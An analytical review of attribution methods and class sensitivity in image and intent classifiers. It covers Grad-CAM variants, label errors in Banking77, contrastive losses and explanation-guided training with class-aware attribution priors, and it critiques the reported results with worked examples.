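Common words can also make the word lists for different classes look similar. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that classify scanned documents, took the top 1 percent of words by attribution score and counted which appeared most often in each class. Words such as "the" and "of" dominated every list, which the study suggests may be mainly because they are frequent in the data. "Tobacco" and "cigarette" also appeared across several classes of one collection. Counting how often a word reaches the top favours words that occur in many documents, a bias that averaging each word's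 score avoids.

The same problem affects keyword lists for intents. Nearly everyone who asks about an alarm uses the word "alarm", so two alarm intents would probably share it as a keyword even if an attribution method gave it only a moderate score. A useful baseline would be the overlap between each class's most frequent words, computed without attribution scores. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* does not report this baseline, so its result can't show how much of the overlap comes from the explanations and how much from the customers' vocabulary.

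### One image, two classes

A test of class sensitivity avoids the vocabulary problem by keeping the input fixed and changing only the class to be explained. The text studies above did not do this, but Williamson, Ji and Dwyer did it for images in *CASE*. They produced one heat map for the class that a network predicted and another for the runner-up, the class with the next highest score. They then measured how many of the top-scored pixels the two maps shared:

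$$F = \frac{|T_{\text{predicted}} \cap T_{\text{runner-up}}|}{k}$$

T is the set of the k highest-scoring pixels in each map, where k is 5 percent of all pixels. Two random sets of this size would share 5 percent of their pixels on average.

A method passed if its median agreement over all images was significantly below 50 percent. Williamson and colleagues checked this with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the images by how far their agreement is from 50 percent, then tests whether the images below 50 percent outweigh those above it. They call the 50 percent threshold lenient, and it is ten times the level expected by chance.

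They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly. The datasets were ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of photographs, and CIFAR-100. They tested Grad-CAM, four of its variants, which differ mainly in how they weight the feature maps, and their own contrastive method, which removes the part of a class's gradient that similar classes share. The results for ImageNet were as follows:

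| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| *CASE* | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

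Grad-CAM failed on three of the four networks, and only the contrastive method passed on all four. A method can pass without its maps differing much, because a median of 48 percent would pass with enough images, while 52 percent would fail. Passing also doesn't guarantee useful maps, since Score-CAM passed on ResNet even though its maps in the example pictures for that network were often identical for the two classes or missing.

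The measured overlap also depends on how many pixels are selected. When Williamson and colleagues raised the selection from 5 to 10 and then 15 percent of the pixels, the maps from their own method agreed more on every network. On ResNet, Grad-CAM's map has only 7 by 7 cells before software enlarges it to the size of the image, so the top 5 percent covers an area of about two and a half cells. With a selection that small, the score depends almost entirely on where the two maps peak.

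Williamson and colleagues argue that the maps for "airplane" and "barbell" should differ more than those for "terrier" and "poodle", but they apply the same threshold to every pair and don't report separate results for close and distant classes. The runner-up is often a close relative of the predicted class, but it can be quite unrelated when the network assigns almost all the probability to one class. The test therefore shows that many methods produce similar maps for the top two classes, but not that the overlap grows as classes become more alike. It also excludes misclassified images, so it doesn't measure the overlap in cases where the network confused two classes.

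### Why the layer makes a difference

All six methods passed on DenseNet when they used its last convolution, but four failed at the final normalisation layer, which comes slightly later. To find out why, Williamson and colleagues counted the active feature maps, meaning those with an average value above 0.001. In DenseNet's last convolution, fewer than 20 maps were active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the layers used for the other networks. At the normalisation layer, around 1,050 were active.

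The researchers think the last convolution responds to each class with a small, distinctive set of feature maps, so the heat maps for two classes combine different feature maps. When a layer has many active feature maps, the classes share more features and their heat maps become more alike. The researchers retrained DenseNet on CIFAR-100 from five random starting points, and every method passed each time, so the result didn't depend on a single training run.

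The count is weaker evidence than it looks because the last convolution in the standard DenseNet-201, which they used, produces only 32 feature maps. The number of active maps could never have reached the hundreds, and fewer than 20 may still be more than half. Before the final normalisation, the network joins these 32 maps to 1,888 others from earlier layers. A heat map from the last convolution therefore covers only a small part of what the classifier uses, and one covering all the maps may not be as distinctive. No experiment varied the number of active maps while keeping the rest of the network the same, so the proposed cause remains a conjecture.

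### Why an older test was easier to pass

Earlier tests compared the heat map for the predicted class with the one for the least likely class instead of the runner-up. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, calculated the correlation between these two maps for 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. In one example, the network's top class was a Welsh corgi and its least likely class was a black widow spider. They reasoned that the least likely class isn't in the picture, so its map should be uninformative and the correlation close to zero. The correlation was close to 1 for Guided Backpropagation and negative for Grad-CAM.

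Li, Bai and colleagues ran a similar test on two other image collections and two networks in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020). The average correlation was 0.99 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.52 for Integrated Gradients and 0.01 for Grad-CAM. By this measure, Grad-CAM was highly sensitive to the class, but it later failed the runner-up test on ResNet and VGG, the two network families Li and colleagues had used.

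An invented example shows how both results can be right. Suppose a network identifies a Blue Grosbeak in a picture with four regions, with Grandala as the runner-up and "teapot" as the least likely class. The heat maps are:

| Region | Blue Grosbeak | Grandala | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Branch | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correlation between the maps for Blue Grosbeak and teapot is −0.82, an excellent result on the older test. The correlation between the maps for Blue Grosbeak and Grandala is 0.94, and both maps have their highest score on the body. The older test checks only whether a method can distinguish a bird from a teapot, and highlighting the body is enough to do that. Li and colleagues themselves describe a low correlation as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

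Another measure of class sensitivity can make an insensitive method look sensitive. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) averages the distance between the heat maps for two classes over many images. For Deep Taylor Decomposition, which Sixt and colleagues found to be insensitive to the class, this distance was zero on some images and large on others. It was large when one class had a negative logit, because the map for that class was then blank. A blank map is very different from the other class's map, but the difference doesn't show which features separate the two classes.

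### When overlap is a fault and when it isn't

In the bird example, the maps for Blue Grosbeak and Grandala overlap heavily, and both can be accurate. If the network relies on the blue body for both species, both maps should highlight it. Overlap is a fault of the method only if the method marks a region for a class whose score doesn't depend on that region.

The results for VGG suggest that some of the overlap reflects evidence the classes really share. Williamson and colleagues masked the top 5 percent of pixels in each method's map and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. It fell by an average of 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM, which had both failed the class-sensitivity test on this network, and by 0.132 for the contrastive method, which had passed. The pixels from the overlapping maps thus mattered more to the prediction. Williamson and colleagues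 similarly conclude that where classes share much of their evidence, masking the shared regions can reduce the probability more than masking the distinctive ones.

This experiment measured only the predicted class. A more direct check would mask the region that both maps highlight and record both classes' logits. If both logits fell by similar amounts, the overlap would reflect the model's behavior, as it does for "alarm" in the alarm classifier. If only the predicted class's logit fell, the runner-up's map would be inaccurate in that region. One weakness of masking is that it produces pictures unlike any in the network's training data. In an example from Li and colleagues, restoring a few pixels of a blurred photograph raised the probability of "aeroplane" from nearly zero to nearly one.

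Low overlap doesn't prove that an explanation is good. If a method picked pixels at random, its maps for the two classes would share about 5 percent of their pixels. It would easily pass the class-sensitivity test, but its maps would be useless. Class-sensitivity tests therefore need a second test that checks whether the highlighted pixels affect the model's output.

Even when overlapping explanations are accurate, they can indicate a problem with the model. If "check" had a weight of 0 in the alarm classifier, query_alarm and set_alarm would tie on "check my alarm", and their explanations would be identical, correctly giving all the credit to "alarm". A better attribution method couldn't identify "check" as the cue that separates the classes, because the classifier wouldn't be using it.

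## Why the same classes are hard to separate in ordinary training

The weight "check" receives depends on training. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss equal to −log p for each training text, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. In the alarm example, training quickly increases the weight of "alarm" for both alarm intents. The classifier then has to tell the two apart using words that occur in only some of the requests.

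### How cross-entropy changes the weight of a word

If W_cw is the alarm classifier's weight of word w for class c, the gradient of the loss L on one text is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{cw}} = (p_c - t_c)\,n_w$$

Here n_w is the number of times the word occurs in the text, and t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Training moves each weight against the gradient, so each text raises its words' weights for the correct class by 1 − p_c and lowers their weights for every other class by that class's probability. In practice a step size scales these changes, but it is 1 here to keep the numbers simple.

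Suppose that all weights start at 0, so each of 77 classes has a probability of 1/77. "Alarm" occurs once in every text of both alarm classes, while "check" occurs in 40 percent of query_alarm texts and in no set_alarm text. Given one text from each alarm class, the query_alarm text raises the weight of "alarm" for query_alarm by 76/77, and the set_alarm text lowers it by 1/77, so the pair raises it by 0.974. The weight of "alarm" for set_alarm rises by the same amount. The weight of "check" rises by an average of 0.4 × 76/77, or 0.395, and only for query_alarm.

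Later in training, on a text about alarms, the model gives each of the two alarm classes a probability of about 0.5 and the other 75 classes almost none. The table compares the two stages. For simplicity, the second column assumes that "check" still has no weight, although in real training the stages overlap.

| Average change per pair of texts | At the start | Once each alarm class has a probability of 0.5 |
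|---|---|---|
| "alarm", weight for query_alarm | +0.974 | 0 |
| "alarm", weight for set_alarm | +0.974 | 0 |
| "check", weight for query_alarm | +0.395 | +0.200 |
| "check", weight for set_alarm | −0.005 | −0.200 |

In the later stage, each query_alarm text raises the weight of "alarm" for query_alarm by 0.5 and each set_alarm text lowers it by 0.5, so the changes cancel. Only "check" still separates the classes. The difference between its weights for the two classes grows by 0.4 per pair in both columns, but in the second column half of that growth comes from a falling weight for set_alarm, which an explanation of the query_alarm logit doesn't show.

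"Alarm" also needs a larger weight than "check" because it must separate the alarm classes from more classes. Its weight must be 6.57 higher for the two alarm classes than for the other 75 to give the two a combined probability of 95 percent. The weights of "check" for query_alarm and set_alarm need to differ by only 2.94 to make query_alarm 19 times as probable as set_alarm. "Alarm" can therefore rank first in an explanation of the logit even if the classifier has learned to use "check" well. The large shared weight also makes the two classes' lists of weights similar, and some contrastive methods use this similarity to choose a contrast class.

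The word "check" can't help the classifier with requests that don't contain it. Out of 100 texts from each class, 60 query_alarm texts and all 100 set_alarm texts would contain "alarm" without "check". If no other word helps, the loss is smallest when the classifier gives set_alarm a probability of 100/160, or 0.625, on each of these 160 texts. It then assigns them all to set_alarm and gets the 60 query_alarm texts wrong. Real requests contain other cues, such as "wake", so a real classifier should do better.

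The last layer of a neural classifier follows the same rule, but its inputs are the outputs of earlier layers instead of word counts. Those layers also change during training, so the calculation only roughly approximates a network. A pretrained language model may already represent "check" and "tell me about" similarly, which would make the cue more common than either wording alone.

### Few examples contain the cue

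With five training texts per class, "alarm" occurs in all five query_alarm texts and "check" in two on average. About 8 percent of such five-text samples don't contain "check" at all, and another 26 percent contain it only once.

Chance differences between the classes can also look like cues. Suppose a neutral word such as "please" occurs in 20 percent of the texts of both classes. It has a 9 percent chance of appearing in at least two of the five query_alarm texts and none of the five set_alarm texts, in which case it would look about as useful as "check". Among 20 such words, one or two would probably look like cues.

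Banking77 has 10,003 training queries, or about 130 per intent, so a cue that appears in 40 percent of a class's queries would appear in about 52 queries in an average class. In *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training*, a RoBERTa classifier reached 92.6 percent accuracy with the full training data but 74.0 percent with five queries per intent. Missing cues would contribute to this gap, but a small sample also makes every other part of the task harder.

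A developer can ask a language model to write more examples, but the new texts may be ambiguous too. In *How DDAIR you?*, Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026) generated training texts with prompts that named only the target intent. They called a text ambiguous if its embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, was closer to the average embedding of another intent's examples than to that of its own. By this measure, less than 20 percent of the texts that one model wrote for Banking77 and CLINC150 were ambiguous. For a set of dialogues with a hospital receptionist robot, more than 40 percent were ambiguous when measured with two of the three embedding models. That set has only eight intents, but even a few classes can be hard to separate if their definitions are broad.

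The researchers then had the language model rewrite the ambiguous texts, this time naming the wrongly matched intent in the prompt. They trained BERT, a small language model, on five real and ten generated texts per intent and measured its macro F1 score, which gives every intent equal weight. With texts from Llama-3 8B, three rounds of rewriting raised the score on Banking77 from 72.1 to at most 72.7. Deleting the ambiguous texts instead lowered it to about 70. The deleted texts may have helped the classifier learn the boundary between intents, or it may have had too few examples left.

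### Where the errors fall

In *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training*, most of the errors on Banking77 fell among intents with overlapping LIME keywords. The supporting chart plots the 15 intents with the most errors against the degree of keyword overlap between pairs of intents, with darker cells for more misclassified queries. The paper concludes that LIME scores would make poor attribution priors for these intents, but it reports no correlation coefficient or other measure of how strongly overlap and errors are related.

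Shared vocabulary tends to make keyword lists overlap, and it could also cause the errors, because it leaves a classifier few cues for separating two intents. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, used word counts, without attributions, to find clusters of similar intents. One cluster contained intents about cards and another contained intents about topping up an account.

LIME explained Llama's predictions, not RoBERTa's, so the chart can't show that RoBERTa confused two intents because it relied on their shared keywords. It may show only that the same intents are similar for both models.

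A stronger test would use attributions from the classifier that made the errors and count its confusions for all 2,926 pairs of intents, including pairs it rarely confused. It would then check whether keyword overlap predicts confusion among pairs whose texts have equally similar vocabularies. If it doesn't, the attributions add nothing to what a plain comparison of the words already predicts.

The study also measured how similar the classes were in three datasets by averaging the sentence embeddings of each class and comparing the averages for every pair. Banking77 and HWU64 contained clusters of very similar classes, while the classes of CLINC150 were more evenly spread and better separated. With five training texts per class, RoBERTa's accuracy was 74.0 percent on Banking77, 75.6 percent on HWU64 and 88.0 percent on CLINC150. Accuracy was highest on CLINC150 even though it has 150 classes,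 about twice as many as either of the other datasets.

Those maps don't use attributions either, so they support the view that the confusion comes from similarity in the data itself. But three datasets are too few to measure how much clustering affects accuracy, and the datasets differ in other ways, such as how many subjects they cover and how carefully people labelled them.

### Wrong labels and overlapping intents

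Some apparent errors may be wrong labels in the dataset. Ying and Thomas suspected this when their classifier predicted a single intent for queries that had up to 16 different labels. They searched the 10,003 training queries for label errors in two ways.

The first method was confident learning, which compares each query's label with the prediction of a classifier that didn't train on that query. They trained the classifier on nine tenths of the data, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every query had a prediction. The method flagged 965 queries whose predictions pointed to a different label, spread over 75 of the 77 intents. The second method looked for pairs of queries with nearly the same meaning but different labels, using a cosine similarity above 0.85 between their embeddings. It flagged 590 queries in 49 intents.

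Only 127 queries appeared on both lists, and the two methods suggested the same replacement label for only 80 of them. Together the lists contain 1,428 queries, or 14 percent of the training data. Ying and Thomas left manual checking of these suspicious labels to later work, so they did not establish how many are wrong.

Some of their examples are plainly mislabeled. "How many days processing new card?" has the label contactless_not_working. Others show that two intents overlap. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" belongs to card_arrival, while "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" belongs to card_delivery_estimate. Neither of these two queries contains a cue that would justify the different labels, so an explanation can't highlight one. *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them* (2022) similarly distinguishes labels swapped between related classes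 from texts that even people acting in good faith find hard to label.

When Ying and Thomas removed all the flagged queries, a classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2 to 92.4 percent. This gain doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, because they removed the queries from the evaluation as well as from the training data. The classifier made about 1,180 errors on the original 10,003 queries and about 650 on the remaining 8,575, a reduction of about 530. If it had misclassified 530 of the 1,428 deleted queries, deleting them would alone explain the whole gain. This is quite possible, since confident learning looks for queries on which a classifier disagrees with the label.

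Results from other datasets suggest roughly how many flagged labels are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Human reviewers confirmed 51 percent of the flagged labels as errors. At that rate, about 490 of the 965 queries flagged in Banking77 would have wrong labels, or 5 percent of the training set.

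The errors in the chart come from test queries, whose labels Ying and Thomas did not examine. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts datasets, lists 3,080 test queries for Banking77. If 5 percent of them were mislabeled, about 150 queries would have wrong labels. RoBERTa misclassified roughly 230 queries when trained on the full data and 800 when trained on five queries per intent. Wrong test labels could therefore explain much of the confusion that remains after full training, but less than a fifth of the confusion after training on five queries per intent. This estimate is rough because the 51 percent comes from other datasets and the test set may have fewer or more wrong labels than the training set.

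The suspicious labels also cluster in intents with similar names. Both methods flagged many queries in pending_top_up and top_up_reverted, and confident learning flagged many in top_up_failed. If annotators and classifiers confuse the same intents, label noise could be another reason keyword overlap and errors occur together.

### Training losses that focus on close classes

Researchers have also tried to separate close classes by changing the loss. For example, supervised contrastive learning trains a network to give similar embeddings to texts of the same class and different embeddings to texts of different classes. "Contrastive" here refers to comparing training examples and is unrelated to contrastive explanations.

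The ordinary supervised contrastive loss gives every text from another class the same importance. Suresh and Ong (2021), in *Not All Negatives are Equal*, changed this because "sad" is much closer to "devastated" than to "happy". They trained a second network alongside the first to estimate which classes are easy to confuse with each text. Their label-aware contrastive loss for text i is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j \in P_i}\log\frac{w_{i,y_i}\,e^{h_i\cdot h_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} w_{i,y_k}\,e^{h_i\cdot h_k/\tau}}$$

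The embedding of text i is h_i, and P_i is the set of other texts in the training batch with the same label, including a copy of text i with some words replaced by synonyms. The label of text k is y_k, and w_{i,y_k} is the second network's probability that text i belongs to class y_k. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If every w is set to 1, the formula becomes the ordinary supervised contrastive loss.

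Suppose a batch contains a query_alarm text and three others, one each from query_alarm, set_alarm and a weather intent, all equally similar to the first. The ordinary loss pushes the first text away from the set_alarm and weather texts with equal force. If the second network gives probabilities of 0.60 to query_alarm, 0.35 to set_alarm and 0.01 to the weather intent, the label-aware loss pushes the first text away from the set_alarm text 35 times as hard as from the weather text. Features shared by query_alarm and set_alarm texts can't reduce this loss much, so training puts more weight on features that distinguish the two classes.

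Suresh and Ong compared the losses on ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, adding cross-entropy to both contrastive losses. From a dataset of conversations with 32 emotions, they also built smaller tasks of four emotions each. They trained a classifier with cross-entropy, counted its confusions and searched all 35,960 possible sets of four for the ones it confused most. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

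| Emotions | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Label-aware contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 58.1 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| Angry, afraid, joyful, sad | 89.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Anxious, apprehensive, afraid, terrified | 56.1 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| Devastated, nostalgic, sad, sentimental | 63.2 | 63.7 | 64.2 |
| Angry, ashamed, furious, guilty | 54.3 | 53.3 | 55.6 |
| Anticipating, excited, hopeful, guilty | 67.4 | 68.1 | 69.5 |

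All the small tasks have four classes, but accuracy with cross-entropy ranges from 54.3 to 89.2 percent, so the similarity of the classes clearly matters much more than their number. The label-aware loss improved on cross-entropy by 1.0 to 2.1 points on the four difficult sets and didn't help on the easy one. This supports the idea behind the loss, but even with it the classifier misclassified 30 to 44 percent of the texts in the difficult sets.

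The label-aware loss also made the classifier more confident in its first choice on the full set of 32 emotions. Suresh and Ong point out that a classifier can be confident and wrong, so this result doesn't show that it found better cues. Lian, Sethares and Hu (2024) later varied the approach in *Learning Label Hierarchy with Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They used similarities between classes to adjust the distances between texts, and drew the texts of each class towards a learned centre. They report better results than the supervised baselines on three text datasets.

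A network trained with a contrastive loss can still miss the discriminative cue. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) showed that contrastive learning without labels may learn a simple feature that separates the training examples and ignore others. In one example, networks learned the object in the background of an image and ignored the digit in front of it. With labels, a network could similarly rely on "alarm" whenever a batch contains no set_alarm text. If a batch of 64 texts draws evenly from 77 classes, a given query_alarm text will have no set_alarm text in its batch about 44 percent of the time. The contrastive part of the loss then doesn't require the network to learn "check", and weighting close classes more heavily can't help if none of their texts are present.

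### Heat maps after contrastive training

In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers with better-separated classes gave less distinct explanations on the larger of their two image datasets. They had expected more distinct ones.

Networks were trained with cross-entropy, the supervised contrastive loss and the triplet loss, which compares each image with one from the same class and one from a different class. The datasets were CIFAR10, which has ten classes of small images, and ImageNet-S50, which has 50 classes of photographs. Each network was trained from five random starting points. A contrastively trained network produces embeddings rather than the class scores (logits) that Grad-CAM needs, so a linear classifier was added to supply them.

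For each image, they made one heat map for the predicted class and one for another class drawn at random. They compared the two using structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. The results for Grad-CAM on ImageNet-S50 were as follows:

| Measure | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percent) | 89.2 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| Similarity of the maps for two classes | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
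| Pixel-flipping score (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The maps for two classes were more alike after both kinds of contrastive training. On CIFAR10, the similarity was below 0.01 for all three losses, which left little room for improvement.

The pixel-flipping score tracks how the prediction changes as software removes pixels, starting with those the explanation ranks highest. Networks trained with the supervised contrastive loss had the best score on both datasets, which would normally mean that their maps highlighted pixels the networks relied on. But Arrighi and colleagues suggest that these networks may respond more reliably to altered images, which would make the score more trustworthy without the explanations being any better.

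The higher similarity of the maps has several possible causes. The supervised contrastive loss produced more compact maps, and two compact maps may look alike because both are blank over most of the image. The contrastively trained networks were also trained on more heavily altered images, used a different optimiser on ImageNet-S50 and were less accurate, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

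The experiment that drew the second class at random also provides little evidence about confusable classes, because with 50 classes the draw picks the one most similar to the predicted class only about 2 percent of the time. Suresh and Ong studied confusable classes but computed no attributions, so neither experiment tested whether a contrastive loss reduces the overlap between explanations for confusable classes.

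## What happens when these explanations are used to train a classifier

Explanation-guided learning adds a second term to the cross-entropy loss. For each training text, software computes the classifier's own attribution scores and penalises their distance from the attribution prior. In the form that *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* uses, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_c + \beta\sum_i (r_i - a_i)^2$$

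Here p_c is the probability of the correct class, r_i is the prior's score for word i, and a_i is the word's Integrated Gradients score in the model being trained. The constant β sets the weight of the second term.

In 2017, Ross and colleagues applied a penalty of this kind to plain input gradients to make a model agree with expert knowledge. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used Integrated Gradients instead because researchers had found that plain gradients explain models inaccurately. They trained a small network to detect toxic comments, using 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Without the penalty, the network gave the harmless sentence "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915. When Liu and Avci set the target attribution of identity terms such as "gay" to 0, the probability fell to 0.141, and overall accuracy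 rose from 95.5 to 95.8 percent.

A second experiment used a target attribution of 1 for a list of toxic words. This improved accuracy by a wide margin when the network had only 1 or 5 percent of the training data. With more data the gain shrank, because the network learned to rely on those words without the target.

Toxicity detection has two classes, so a toxic word supports one and counts against the other. Intent classification has several classes, and for such tasks Liu and Avci's loss has a separate target for each word in each class. A developer could therefore set the target for "check" to 1 in query_alarm and −1 in set_alarm. The loss above has only one set of targets per text, so it can't express this contrast.

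### How a shared keyword in the prior can cause errors

Suppose the prior for set_alarm requests rewards only "set" and "alarm", with a score of 5 each. In the alarm classifier, "alarm" has a weight of 3 for both alarm intents, and "check my alarm" gets logits of 4 for query_alarm and 3 for set_alarm. Integrated Gradients returns the weights here, so the prior pulls both words' weights for set_alarm towards 5. Once the weight of "alarm" for set_alarm passes 4, the classifier assigns "check my alarm" to set_alarm. At 5, set_alarm is 2.7 times as probable as query_alarm.

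This error requires an imbalance between the classes, so if the prior for query_alarm requests also pulls "alarm" towards 5, the word cancels out again. That prior can still harm the classifier if it gives "check" a score of 0. Suppose β is 1 and only the two alarm intents compete. Cross-entropy alone would keep raising the weight of "check" for query_alarm, but the penalty grows with the square of that weight. The total loss on "check my alarm" is smallest at a weight of 0.22, where the probability of query_alarm is only 0.56.

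Training can avoid this penalty by lowering the weight of "check" for set_alarm instead. A weight of −3 for set_alarm would raise the probability of query_alarm to 0.96 without changing the explanation of the query_alarm logit. This would not work if the penalty applied to the probability instead of the logit, because the score of "check" would rise too. The CAP paper doesn't specify whether it explains the logit or the probability.

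### A prior based on grammar

The prior can include "check" without any comparison between classes. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*, observed that the main verb of a request usually names the action and its object names what the action applies to, as in "delete all the alarms". They used a grammatical parser to find these words, then gave them a target of 1 and all other words a target of 0. For "check my alarm", both "check" and "alarm" would get a target of 1.

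In a test of the marks, three language experts saw only the marked words of each request and had to name its intent. They were right 96.3 percent of the time on ATIS, a set of questions about air travel, and 97.8 percent on SNIPS, which covers subjects such as music and restaurants. Most of their mistakes involved similar classes. For example, two of the three took "show Lufthansa flights" for a question about airlines, but its labeled intent was flights. Any prior could be tested this way, and one that marked only shared keywords would do badly on confusable classes.

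Training BERT towards the marks raised its accuracy on ATIS from 97.2 to 97.6 percent, a difference of three or four test requests. Three weaker networks gained between two and four points. These gains are hard to credit to the marks, because Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya compared the marks with attributions averaged over all classes. If the attributions explained probabilities, each word's scores would average to zero whatever the network learned, so the penalty for differing from the marks would have no effect on training. If they explained logits, a network could avoid the penalty by adding the same amount to every logit, which changes no prediction. The paper doesn't make clear which output the attributions explained.

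### Class-Aware Attribution Prior

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* introduced Class-Aware Attribution Prior (CAP) in December 2025. CAP takes its scores from a large language model whose prompt lists the competing classes. The prompt for Llama-3-8B-Instruct contains task instructions, the full list of intents and the request. Software then produces 100 incomplete versions of the request. Some are missing one word, and the others are missing several words chosen at random, between two and seven for a 12-word request.

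For each version, the software reads off the probability p that Llama gives to the correct label and converts it to z = −1/log p. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, then finds the word scores α:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \sum_{j=1}^{100}(z_j - \alpha\cdot m_j)^2 + 0.1\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2$$

The row m_j has a one for each word kept in version j and a zero for each word deleted. LIME is similar, but CAP adds the list of intents, transforms the probabilities and weights all versions equally. For the 10,003 training queries of Banking77, CAP needs about a million probabilities from Llama.

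The list adds contrast by limiting the alternatives. Without it, Llama can assign probability to any label it might generate, including "alarm_check" or "show alarms". The list should shift most of the probability to the listed intents, so if deleting "check" makes set_alarm more likely, the probability of query_alarm falls and "check" gets a higher score.

The list doesn't single out set_alarm, though. Suppose the alarm classifier takes Llama's place and the software uses each of the six versions of "check my alarm" that keep one or two words. The regression then gives these scores:

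| Intents in the list | "check" | "my" | "alarm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Only query_alarm and set_alarm | 2.53 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

With all 77 intents, "alarm" still ranks first, because deleting it makes 75 unrelated intents more probable. "Check" ranks first only when the list of intents contains just the two rivals. This suggests that a short list of likely rivals would work better than the full list, but the researchers didn't try one. "My" has no effect on any of these probabilities, but it gets a positive score because the regression has no constant term and so divides the average level of z among the words.

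The transform matters most when Llama is nearly certain of the label:

| p | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/log p | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.44 | 9.5 | 99.5 | 999.5 |

This can help discriminative cues. In the 77-class classifier with weights three times as large, where query_alarm has a probability of 0.95, deleting "alarm" lowers that probability much more than deleting "check" does. After the transform, the two drops are nearly equal (19.8 and 19.0) because deleting either word leaves the classifier no longer nearly certain.

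The same stretching makes CAP sensitive to tiny differences between probabilities near 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 changes z by 900, far more than the whole range from 0 to 0.99, so a few versions with very confident predictions can dominate the regression. The transform was introduced because a label made of several tokens can have an extremely small probability, but it does little for such cases. Probabilities of one in a million and one in a thousand become 0.07 and 0.14, while their logarithms differ by 6.9.

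A hybrid version combines the CAP scores with LIME scores from Llama and Integrated Gradients scores from RoBERTa. It normalises the three sets, then takes either the mean or the maximum for each word. Suppose "check" scores 0.6 in CAP, 0.2 in LIME and 0.3 in Integrated Gradients, while "alarm" scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7. CAP alone ranks "check" first, but the hybrid ranks "alarm" first with either rule. The researchers accept this mixture because they want the prior to contain both the words that identify the subject and the words that separate close classes.

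### Accuracy with five examples per intent

The researchers trained RoBERTa-base with each prior, setting β to 1. For the Integrated Gradients prior, they first trained RoBERTa normally, computed its attributions on the training texts, and used those attributions to train a new copy from scratch. The table gives test accuracy in percent with five training examples per intent.

| Prior | HWU64 | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
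|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.56 | 74.04 | 87.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 77.04 | 79.09 | 89.58 |
| LIME | 77.13 | 78.50 | 89.24 |
| CAP | 76.57 | 78.83 | 89.20 |
| Integrated Gradients and LIME | 77.88 | 78.57 | 89.64 |
| CAP and Integrated Gradients | 78.16 | 78.89 | 89.58 |
| CAP and LIME | 77.50 | 78.31 | 89.00 |
| All three (hybrid) | 79.09 | 78.63 | 89.69 |

Every prior beat the baseline, but CAP did no better than LIME overall. It was 0.56 points worse on HWU64, which contains the alarm requests, and 0.33 points better on Banking77, a difference of about 10 of the 3,080 test queries. The two scored almost the same on CLINC150. The researchers attribute the smaller gains on CLINC150 to its better-separated classes, for which LIME's simpler hints are enough.

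On Banking77, the best prior came from RoBERTa itself. It contains only what an ordinary copy of the model had learned from the same five examples per intent, so its five-point gain can't come from outside knowledge about rival classes. Training the model twice might help by itself, as might a penalty that limits overfitting.

The main evidence for CAP is the hybrid's result on HWU64. Adding CAP to the Integrated Gradients and LIME priors raised accuracy there by 1.21 points, compared with 0.06 on Banking77 and 0.05 on CLINC150. That gain depends on how the hybrid combines the scores. Taking the maximum gave 79.09 percent accuracy, but taking the mean gave 77.41 percent, which is lower than Integrated Gradients and LIME achieved without CAP.

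The researchers say they used separate validation data to choose between mean and maximum. The rule they chose also had the higher test accuracy in all 12 comparisons, which is surprising given that the difference was as small as 0.08 points.

### The baseline and the missing spread

The tables don't show how much accuracy varies across repeated runs, although with five examples it depends heavily on which examples the model gets and on its random starting point. Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Intent Detection via Contrastive Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, trained each model five times on the same three datasets. For a strong competing method, they report variances of 0.88 on Banking77 and 1.00 on HWU64, or standard deviations of about one point. Most differences between the priors are smaller than that.

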